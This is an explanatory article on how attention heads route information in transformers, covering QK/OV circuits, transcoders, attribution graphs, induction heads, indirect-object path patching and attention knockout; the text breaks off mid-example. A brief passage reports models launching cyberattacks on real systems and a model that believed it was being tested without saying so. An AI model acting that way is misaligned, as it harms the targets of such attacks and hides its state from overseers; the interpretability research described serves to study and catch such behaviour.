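# Explaining information routing in transformers: why attention heads attend where they do, and when it matters for safety

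## What is information routing in a transformer, and what would explain it?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually a sequence of pieces of text, and nearly all current large language models are transformers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design for machine translation. Some of its layers work on each place in the text separately. Others perform attention, which brings information from one place to another. Information routing is the movement that attention performs: which earlier places a given place draws on, and how heavily. What travels along the route is the content. (In mixture-of-experts models "routing" also means choosing which sub-network processes a token, which is a different matter.)

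Explaining routing is a task for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would give developers a more systematic way to explain known safety problems and to find new ones. Most of the vocabulary researchers now use to discuss attention comes from their paper.

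### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, for example, "Ralph" with a space in front is often one token, while "Ralph" without the space becomes "R" and "alph". Each token occupies a position in the sequence, and at each position the model predicts the next token.

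In the invented prompt "Maria put the letter in the drawer. An hour later she came back and opened the", a good next word is "drawer". The model has to produce it at the last position, where the token is "the", but that word alone doesn't favour "drawer" over "window". The information the model needs is about ten tokens back.

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The list had 512 entries in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues and can have tens of thousands in large models. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, the residual stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A final matrix converts the last vector at each position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and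 those scores become the prediction.

A standard layer has two parts. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons. The MLP processes each position separately, using the same weights, so the MLP at "the" cannot use anything stored at "drawer".

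Only attention connects positions in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a "zero-layer" model, which has no attention. It can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding MLP layers would allow a more elaborate calculation at each position, but each prediction would still depend on a single token.

### What an attention head computes

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer, and described the layer as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one shared matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is mathematically the same as each head adding its own output to the residual stream, so a researcher can study one head at a time.

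An attention head processes one position at a time, called the query position. It compares that position with every position the head can read from, called the key positions. In a language model that predicts the next token, the key positions are the query position itself and all earlier ones. A mask blocks later positions so that the model cannot use the text it is supposed to predict.

1. The head multiplies the residual stream at the query position by a weight matrix W_Q to get a query vector.
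2. It multiplies the residual stream at each key position by W_K to get a key vector, and by W_V to get a value vector.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key. This number is the attention score, the raw measure of how well the two match. (Models also divide it by the square root of the key's length, which keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores.)
4. It applies softmax to the scores: it raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The outcome is a set of positive weights that add up to one. The weights for all query positions together make up the attention pattern.
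5. It adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at the query position.

For example, suppose the query is (1, 1) and the head can attend to three positions with keys (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The dot products give scores of 2, 1 and 0 (ignoring the square root), and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values at these positions are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the head's output before W_O is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30, or about 14.

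Now change the third key from (0, 0) to (1, 2) and leave everything else alone.

| Position | Value | Old key | Old score | Old weight | New key | New score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 20 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 30 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 2) | 3 | 0.67 |

The output rises from about 14 to about 24 because the head shifted its attention to a different position, although no value changed. If we instead keep the original keys and raise the first value from 10 to 40, the output rises to about 34 and every attention weight stays the same. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell whether the routing or the content had changed.

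### Why researchers can study "where" apart from "what"

Elhage and colleagues rewrote these steps so that the division is visible in the weights themselves. Queries and keys never appear except in a dot product with each other, so one can multiply their matrices together and drop the intermediate vectors. Writing x_q and x_k for the residual streams at the query and key positions, the score is

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

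The value and output matrices likewise always act one after the other, and they merge into a single matrix W_OV = W_O W_V. If A(q, k) is the weight that softmax assigns to key position k, the head's output at position q is

output(q) = Σ_k A(q, k) W_OV x_k.

The QK circuit, which consists of W_QK and the computation around it, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, which includes W_OV, determines what the head writes given where it attends. In the output equation, the attention weights A only mix positions, and W_OV only transforms the vector at each position. One can therefore hold the attention pattern fixed and study what information moves through it, or study the pattern separately from that information.

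The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in x_q when x_k is fixed and linear in x_k when x_q is fixed. If the residual stream at the key position is a sum of two parts, the score is the sum of the scores each part would produce alone. Softmax doesn't preserve this additivity, so the score is much easier to decompose than the attention weight computed from it.

Both equations simplify real models slightly. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it (layer normalisation). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that if one treats the scale factor as a constant, the rest of this step folds into the neighbouring weights. Position complicates the equations more. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which alter the query and key transformations according to each token's position, so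 the score also depends on positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

The split between QK and OV can make attention heads produce a particular kind of error. Elhage and colleagues trained small models with one attention layer and no MLPs, and found heads that had learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit of such a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no information about which preposition is at the query position, so a head that raises the probability of the two correct phrases must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the heads they examined.

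In models with more layers, the separation holds within each head but not across the network. Each head writes its output to the residual stream, and later heads compute their queries and keys from that stream, so an earlier head's output can determine where a later head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition when the earlier output shapes a later head's query, and K-composition when it shapes a later head's key.

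### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The equations express a score in terms of two long vectors, which a person cannot read directly. Individual entries of the residual stream need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Neurons in the MLP layers seem more likely to have individual meanings, since the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model spreads each concept across many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*).

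Interpretability researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (the network's internal values) that is meant to represent one concept, such as "surname" or "text in French". Researchers try to approximate each activation as closely as possible with a sum of a few features, each multiplied by how strongly it is present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to do this. Its encoder computes how active each feature in a large dictionary is, and its decoder adds up the active features, weighted by those values, to reconstruct the activation. Training penalises both poor reconstructions and having many features active at once.

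A transcoder has the same structure and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by two equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and z lists the feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The dictionary is usually far larger than the vector it describes; the transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. The practical advantage of a transcoder over an SAE is that it imitates a computation rather than only describing a state. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the strength of the direct link between an earlier feature and a later one at the same position is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a number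 that is the same for every input. Transcoder features also seem to be about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from each without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

The equations can make these features seem more firmly established than they are. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of their features are close copies of single MLP neurons. In the late layers of several models, these copies account for more than half of all feature activations. The remaining features varied more between training runs, although many corresponded to recognisable concepts. A feature is best regarded as a candidate unit produced by a particular tool, so any explanation of routing in terms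 of features is subject to the same uncertainty.

Transcoders also don't explain how information moves between positions. Each one reads and writes at a single position, as *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out. Even a perfect transcoder for every MLP in the model would not explain how information got from "drawer" to "the".

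### What a routing explanation has to answer

A plot of an attention pattern shows the result of the QK computation but not the reasons for it. The QK circuit therefore still needs explaining, although *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls it "already legible" because anyone can plot and read an attention pattern, and treats the OV circuit as the opaque half. The plot also doesn't establish that the attention mattered. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, caution that attention indicates where information may flow, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it.

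Kamath and colleagues give an example of how little an explanation contains when it leaves out why a model attends to a particular word. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku received the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continued with "Sally". An earlier analysis traced the output straight back to the word "Sally" in the first sentence. In effect, this explains only that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", and not how it came to attend there, which is the interesting part of the computation.

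Another of their prompts helps distinguish the different things one might want to know. It is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model outputs "B".

Several heads in a layer may attend to the same option, and their attention weights alone do not show which of them carried the information. The amount a head moves depends on both the attention weight and the size of the value vector it multiplies. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often attend to a default token when nothing matches, and that the value vector there is small, so a weight near one can move almost nothing. A head can also attend to the right token and write something irrelevant, as the online explainer *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* notes. The claim that a head carried the information is therefore about its attention pattern, its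 OV circuit, and the later layers that use what it wrote.

That head's score at option B was high because, under W_QK, something in x_q at the final position matched something in x_k at option B. Explaining such a match often requires looking at earlier layers. For example, Elhage and colleagues found what they named induction heads, which continue repeated text by attending to the token just after an earlier copy of the current token. In the Aunt Sally sentence, such a head would attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". It can do so only because a head in an earlier layer has already copied "the previous token was Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where it becomes part of the key. The induction head's attention pattern alone would show that it attends to "Sally", but not the mechanism that causes it to.

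An explanation should also account for why the other positions received less attention. Options A and C are also answers to the question, in the same format and a few tokens away, so a reason for attending to B that applies equally to them doesn't explain why the head attends to B instead. In the worked example, the first position's score stayed at 2, but its weight fell from 0.67 to 0.24 because another position's score rose.

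## Why do feature-based methods take routing as given?

Some of the most detailed feature-based explanations of language models are attribution graphs, which are diagrams of what happens inside a model on one prompt. Most of the nodes are transcoder features, and the edges show how strongly each node influenced later ones. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended a procedure by Dunefsky and colleagues to build these graphs. The procedure traces what attention heads carry from one position to another, but does not try to explain why the heads attended where they did.

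### How researchers build an attribution graph

1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder it imitates the MLPs with sparse features, but each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They substitute the transcoder for the model's MLPs and leave the attention layers alone. In a small 18-layer model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.
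3. They choose a prompt and correct the substitute until it matches the original exactly on that prompt. To do so, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, in the form of "error nodes". They also take the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run and hold them constant, or "freeze" them.
4. They compute the edges. The edge from a source s to a later target t has the strength A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t). Here a_s is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) is the effect that each unit of activation has on the target's input, added up over every path through the residual stream and the frozen heads. A source can be a feature, an input token or an error node. A target is a feature or one of the model's output scores.
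5. They prune the graph, which can otherwise have millions of edges. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about a fifth of the behavior the graph accounts for.

Ameisen and colleagues treat the graph as a set of hypotheses. To test one, they suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

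### Why freeze the attention patterns?

Freezing makes the influence of one feature on another linear. The total input to any feature is then the sum of its incoming edges, so each edge's contribution is well defined.

Treating a feature's effect through a head as linear requires freezing the attention weights. The head's output at query position q is Σ_k A(q, k) W_OV x_k, where x_k includes the features at key position k. If the weights A are constants, doubling a feature doubles what it contributes at the query position. In the real model, the feature can also change the attention score, and softmax then changes the weights at every position.

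For example, suppose a head can read from two positions. The first holds a feature with activation a, which adds a to both the attention score and the value. The second has a score and a value of zero. When a is 2, the first position gets a weight of 0.88 and the head's output is 1.76. With the pattern frozen, halving the activation halves the output to 0.88. In the real head, the weight also drops, to 0.73, so the output is 0.73. The difference of 0.15 is the feature's effect on routing, and the graph has no edge for it.

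Ameisen and colleagues describe freezing attention patterns as a standard way to split the study of transformers into two steps. The first is to explain what the model does given its attention patterns, and the second is to explain why it has those patterns. The split follows the one Elhage and colleagues drew between the OV and QK circuits. Attribution graphs cover only the first step.

### What a frozen pattern hides

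On some prompts, the first step explains little. For the Aunt Sally prompt, which ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph has direct edges from features for the earlier word "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the output "Sally". These edges are correct because attention heads did carry the name forward.

However, the heads could have found the name by several different rules. They might attend to the most recent name, to the name of any aunt, or to whatever followed the last "Aunt". All of these rules lead to "Sally" here, and all would produce the same edge. If the first sentence had gone on to mention an Uncle Bob, the first rule would have led to "Bob" and the others still to "Sally". Someone who knows only the edge cannot predict which would happen. Ameisen and colleagues conceded that one might see this as a step backwards, because earlier methods could already explain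 how small models complete repeated text. (Kamath and colleagues later traced the match to particular pairs of features.)

The multiple-choice question about the end of World War II has a similar problem. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the tokens following "(b)", but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. In a separate investigation, the team found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that they were crucial. The team still could not say with confidence how the model got from these features to "B". One possibility was that the model tags "B" and "1945" with a shared marker and uses it to attend straight back to the letter.

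A graph can also make an important word look irrelevant. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model finishes the acronym with "DAG". The graph connects "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to this output, but shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by shaping the attention patterns.

The team's standard tests would not reveal the mistake. When the researchers suppress a feature, they also hold the attention patterns at their original values, so the experiment, like the graph, leaves out any effect the feature has on routing. A successful test therefore supports the graph's account of what the heads carried, but provides no evidence about why they attended where they did.

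Freezing attention also makes it harder to get from single prompts to general rules. The direct connection between two features at the same position has a fixed strength, but between positions its strength depends on the attention pattern, which changes from prompt to prompt. The basic version of Ameisen and colleagues' prompt-independent weights leaves out attention entirely. They considered calculating a separate weight for each head, but noted that this would be useful only with some understanding of what determines where heads attend.

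### Why it is hard to tell which heads carried an edge

Even with the attention patterns frozen, it is hard to work out how much each head contributes to an edge, although the edge's total strength is easy to compute.

Once a pattern is frozen, each head is just a fixed linear map from the residual streams at all positions to what the head adds to them. Call this map M_{l,h} for head h in layer l, and let I stand for the residual stream passing through unchanged. Leaving aside the normalisation factors, the combined effect of L layers is

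J = (I + Σ_h M_{L,h}) ⋯ (I + Σ_h M_{1,h}).

The researchers can compute the total from this product with a single backward pass. To see which heads contributed, they would have to multiply out the brackets, which gives a separate term for every route. At each layer the information either stays in the residual stream or goes through one of the H heads, so there are (H + 1)^L routes through L layers. With 12 heads per layer, there are 169 routes through two layers and about 138 billion through ten.

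Kamath and colleagues point out that cross-layer transcoders do not solve this problem. They think a search algorithm could plausibly pick out the important routes, but leave that for future work. They instead solve it by placing features at every layer, so that no edge spans more than one attention layer. The drawback is that influence through the MLPs is no longer linear.

### Have researchers neglected routing?

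Ameisen and colleagues, who developed attribution graphs, called missing attention circuits a significant limitation and reported many cases in which it "renders our attribution graphs essentially useless". They suspected that attention was the crux on a wide variety of prompts, and called the problem one of the most important directions for future work. *Biology*, a companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), applied the graphs to nine behaviors of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Kamath and colleagues, it proposed some hypotheses about attention that the team could not check at the time. The team had also wondered how the model answers a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit". The graph showed features for "small" leading to features for "large". The researchers guessed that certain heads reverse the meaning of what they carry, but could not confirm this or explain what would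 activate such heads on this prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues also said they focused on case studies where attention was not central. Because those prompts are not a fair sample, the successes are weak evidence of how often a graph would be useful on a prompt someone else picked.

The available tools are further evidence that work on routing has lagged. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presented a tool for browsing what an attention head does across a large body of text. Researchers already had such tools for neurons and for features of the MLPs and the residual stream, and the paper calls feature visualisation "essential" to studying them. It also states that its Anthropic authors do not know how to do for an attention layer what transcoders do for an MLP. The paper appeared in May 2026, more than a year after the same company published its first attribution graphs.

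The difficulty of the problem explains at least part of the delay. An MLP consists of neurons, each of which writes along a single direction. A transcoder can have the same architecture, and each of its features is simple enough to describe separately. An attention head, by contrast, compares two positions along many dimensions at once, and can write many different things. Luger and colleagues list four obstacles to finding an equivalent of transcoder features for attention:

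- Nobody yet knows what such units generally look like.
- One head can perform several unrelated jobs.
- One job may be spread over several heads (attention superposition), although the team has no confirmed example in a real language model.
- Even a correctly isolated unit may be too complex to describe.

Page counts in a recent survey suggest a similar imbalance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter of about 22 pages on extracting features, and roughly one of those pages covers training models to have sparse attention. This is a crude measure, since the survey also discusses attention elsewhere, for instance by using induction heads as a case study in three chapters.

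However, research on attention is older than research on sparse features in large models. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2019 researchers were visualising attention patterns and already arguing about whether the patterns explain a model's decisions. Elhage and colleagues separated the QK and OV circuits in 2021, and detailed studies of particular heads followed in 2022 and 2023. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reached models with billions of parameters only by mid-2024. In 2025 Kamath and colleagues broke attention scores down into pairs of features. Other researchers have tried to rewrite whole attention layers in sparse form, for example with attention-output SAEs and Lorsa.

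Researchers have therefore not neglected attention in general, but they have arguably neglected the narrower task of explaining attention patterns in terms of features as thoroughly as transcoders explain MLPs. Even sparse versions of attention layers do not accomplish this. Luger and colleagues note that these methods simplify what attention writes but leave the QK circuits, which determine where it attends, as hard to interpret as before.

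### How much does the gap matter?

One argument for leaving routing out is that attribution graphs have produced explanations that hold up in tests without explaining routing. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, which fits this explanation less well. Attention has to bring the two numbers together, but the interesting part is the arithmetic, which the graph describes.

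In other cases, we can understand a head just by looking at what it attends to. Luger and colleagues describe an early-layer head that attends from "776" to "1". The model's tokenizer splits 1776 into these two pieces, so it is easy to see that the head links the parts of a year.

This becomes less reliable deeper in the model. The same researchers found a middle-layer head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The word "a" alone doesn't explain why, but the text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia features at that position. The middle-layer head seems to connect places with things that do not belong with them. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

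A second argument is that safety work may not need a complete explanation of any kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team's main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on reading what they write. Another is that models have misbehaved in ways that call for investigation, including by launching cyberattacks on real systems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al.,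 2025) describes it as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards solving practical problems directly.

Some newer tools do not deal with routing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method describes what the residual stream contains at a given position but does not trace which earlier positions the information came from.

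These changes of direction concern complete explanation in general, so they are weak evidence that routing is unimportant. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which factors in the context drove its decision. A description of the model's internal state may answer the first question, but the second also depends on which parts of the context the model drew on, which is a question about routing.

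## How do experiments on attention heads separate routing from content?

Researchers were already debating how to interpret attention weights before transformers became standard. Many earlier language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Designers often added a single attention layer, which took a weighted average of the network's vectors for all the words to produce one vector for the final prediction. The attention weights were easy to plot as a heat map over the text, and many people took the heavily weighted words to be the reasons for the prediction.

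### The dispute over attention maps

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They reasoned that if so, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither expectation held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance, where 1 is perfect agreement, was about 0.44 on film reviews and 0.07 on one class of newsgroup posts.

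Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. One negative review contained the words "what a waste of time", and its heat map highlighted "waste". They found another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's score stayed at 0.01.

In this experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the routing but held the content fixed, since the vectors being averaged stayed the same. One likely reason the change made so little difference is that a recurrent network had already mixed information between words before the attention layer. The vector at "was" can therefore contain much of the information from "waste". When they used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.67.

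Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that normally compute them, then chosen new weights separately for each text, with few constraints. Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention. On one news dataset, a model that weighted every word equally scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention, so changing the weights on that dataset could reveal little about whether attention explains a model's predictions.

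They then trained whole models to give the same predictions as the originals while attending differently. This worked, although the attention weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's results. To test whether these adversarial weights were as informative as the originals, they gave each set to a simple network that looks at one word at a time. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and only 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The adversarial weights also did much worse than the originals on two of the other three datasets.

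Despite their titles, both papers support the view that learned attention weights are not arbitrary, but that a heat map alone cannot establish that a model gave its answer because of the highlighted words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. A faithful explanation matches what the model actually computed, and explaining routing requires this kind.

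*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how researchers moved from looking at attention to intervening on it. Early visual studies found heads that linked verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake". Michel and colleagues then removed the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, one at a time and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important. Removing a head tests its causal effect, but it deletes both where the head attends and what it writes, so this method cannot establish which of the two mattered.

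### Induction heads: one head writes what another head's key reads

Induction heads, which continue repeated text such as "Aunt Sally", are an early case of researchers working out why a head attends where it does. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by two behaviors on repeated sequences of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one. In copying, it raises the score of whatever token it attends to. The QK circuit handles prefix matching and the OV circuit handles copying, so the definition separates routing from content.

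The mechanism needs two heads in sequence. At "Sally", a previous-token head adds the information that the preceding token was "Aunt". The induction head's key at "Sally" includes this information, so the key matches the query at the second "Aunt".

Olsson and colleagues tested the role of the keys by changing the architecture. A model with one attention layer cannot build this circuit, because there is no earlier head to write the note. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before:

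k_j ← s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The values stay the same, so the change affects only where a head can attend. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an improvement ordinary one-layer models never showed.

In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later removed the 1% and 3% of heads with the strongest prefix matching in larger models, and concluded that such heads are essential for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

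A different circuit can produce the same attention pattern. As *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains, the first head can instead attend from the second "Aunt" to the first and copy the first one's position to the second. The later head uses that position in its query and attends to the next position. In both circuits the later head attends from "Aunt" to "Sally", but here the information that determines where it attends arrives through the query rather than through the key. To tell the circuits apart, researchers have to intervene on queries and keys separately.

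### Patching queries, keys and values

Patching means replacing an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt, then checking whether the output changes accordingly. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) explains that patching a head's query (Q) or key (K) changes only its attention pattern, while patching its value (V) changes only what the head collects. Patching Q or K therefore tests routing at that head, and patching V tests content.

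### The indirect object study

The best-known use of this method is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper measures the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". This difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

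As a source of replacement values they used sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats and so nothing marks one as the answer. Their technique, path patching, isolates the direct effect of one head on another:

1. Run the model on both sentences and record what every head writes.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sending head's output taken from the other sentence and every other head frozen. Record the query, key or value that the receiving head would now compute.
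3. Run the original sentence once more, replace only that query, key or value, and let the rest of the model respond.

Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues found that three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) had the largest positive effect on the answer. These "name movers" attend from the last position to "Mary". To test what the heads move, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time. The name movers would copy "John" just as readily, so the model's choice of "Mary" depends on where they attend.

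Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". The name movers' values seemed only to copy names, and their keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to reflect which name would repeat. The team therefore patched the queries and found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 mattered. When they patched these heads' effect on the name movers' queries, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The team called the four "S-inhibition heads" because these heads steer attention away from the subject of the sentence.

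What these heads write could identify the name to avoid, its position, or both. To find out, Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from sentences that changed one signal and kept the other. The logit difference was roughly

2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal,

where each signal is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if the name is unrelated. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. With both signals reversed, the measured value was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary". Position matters more, which means that the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence.

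For the S-inhibition heads, the values mattered most, the keys had some effect and the queries had no significant direct effect. These heads read from the second "John", where earlier heads have stored the position of the first. Some of those earlier heads attend directly to the first "John", and others are induction heads, which attend to the word after it. When the researchers patched the induction heads' keys, they found the previous-token heads that the two-step mechanism predicts. Patching the queries had no significant effect, which supports the key-based version of the circuit over the query-based one.

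So the same information can switch roles as it passes through the model. An S-inhibition head copies the position of the first "John" to the end of the sentence as content. One or two layers later, that position is part of the name movers' query, where it controls routing.

The explanation also predicts a way to confuse the model. If it works by avoiding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" did no harm. (They conceded that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.)

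The circuit of 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, but it is incomplete because the MLPs also matter, and the study did not explain how. Later work found that the circuit varies with the prompt. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. A small effect from removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use it.

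### Attention knockout

Path patching takes a lot of work, and often a researcher only wants to know whether information travels between two positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced a simpler test for this, called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They set the attention scores between two chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of a layer. The attention weights become zero, so no information can pass directly between those positions in that layer.

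One experiment used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". Blocking attention from the last position to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention from the last position to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position seems to collect the relation ("is owned by") first and then use it to get the right fact from the subject.

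Geva and colleagues also examined the information at the subject's last token before it moved. They converted the vector there into its 50 top-scoring words and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the early MLPs' updates at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. In the models they studied, GPT-2 and GPT-J, the early MLPs therefore prepare most of the content, and attention later picks out the part needed for the prediction. Other models may differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more at this position than the MLPs do.

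Knockout shows that a connection matters, but not why the head attended there or whether another prompt would have changed the route or the content. Information may already have passed between the positions in an earlier layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked several consecutive layers at once (nine of GPT-2's 48). Knockout also raises the weights on the remaining positions, because the softmax redistributes the blocked position's weight among them. For example, a head with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on values of 10, 20 and 30 has an output of about 14. Blocking the first position raises the other weights to 0.73 and 0.27, and the output to about 23. Some of a knockout's effect can therefore come from the higher weights on other positions rather than from the loss of the blocked information.

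### The pattern-versus-value test

A more direct way to separate routing from content is to take two prompts on which the model behaves differently and exchange one half of the attention computation at a time. If A₁ and V₁ are the attention patterns and values on the first prompt, and A₂ and V₂ those on the second, the experimenter runs the second prompt and compares two changes:

- **Patterns alone:** the heads use A₁ with V₂, so they attend as on the first prompt but collect what the second prompt provides.
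- **Values alone:** the heads use A₂ with V₁, so they attend as on the second prompt but collect what the first prompt provides.

Suppose the first prompt is "The red box holds a key and the blue box holds a coin. Maria opened the red box and found a", and the second says that Maria opened the blue box. Take the score for "key" minus the score for "coin" as the measure of behavior. Say it is 4 on the first prompt and −2 on the second, a gap of 6. The experimenter patches every head in the second half of the model and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

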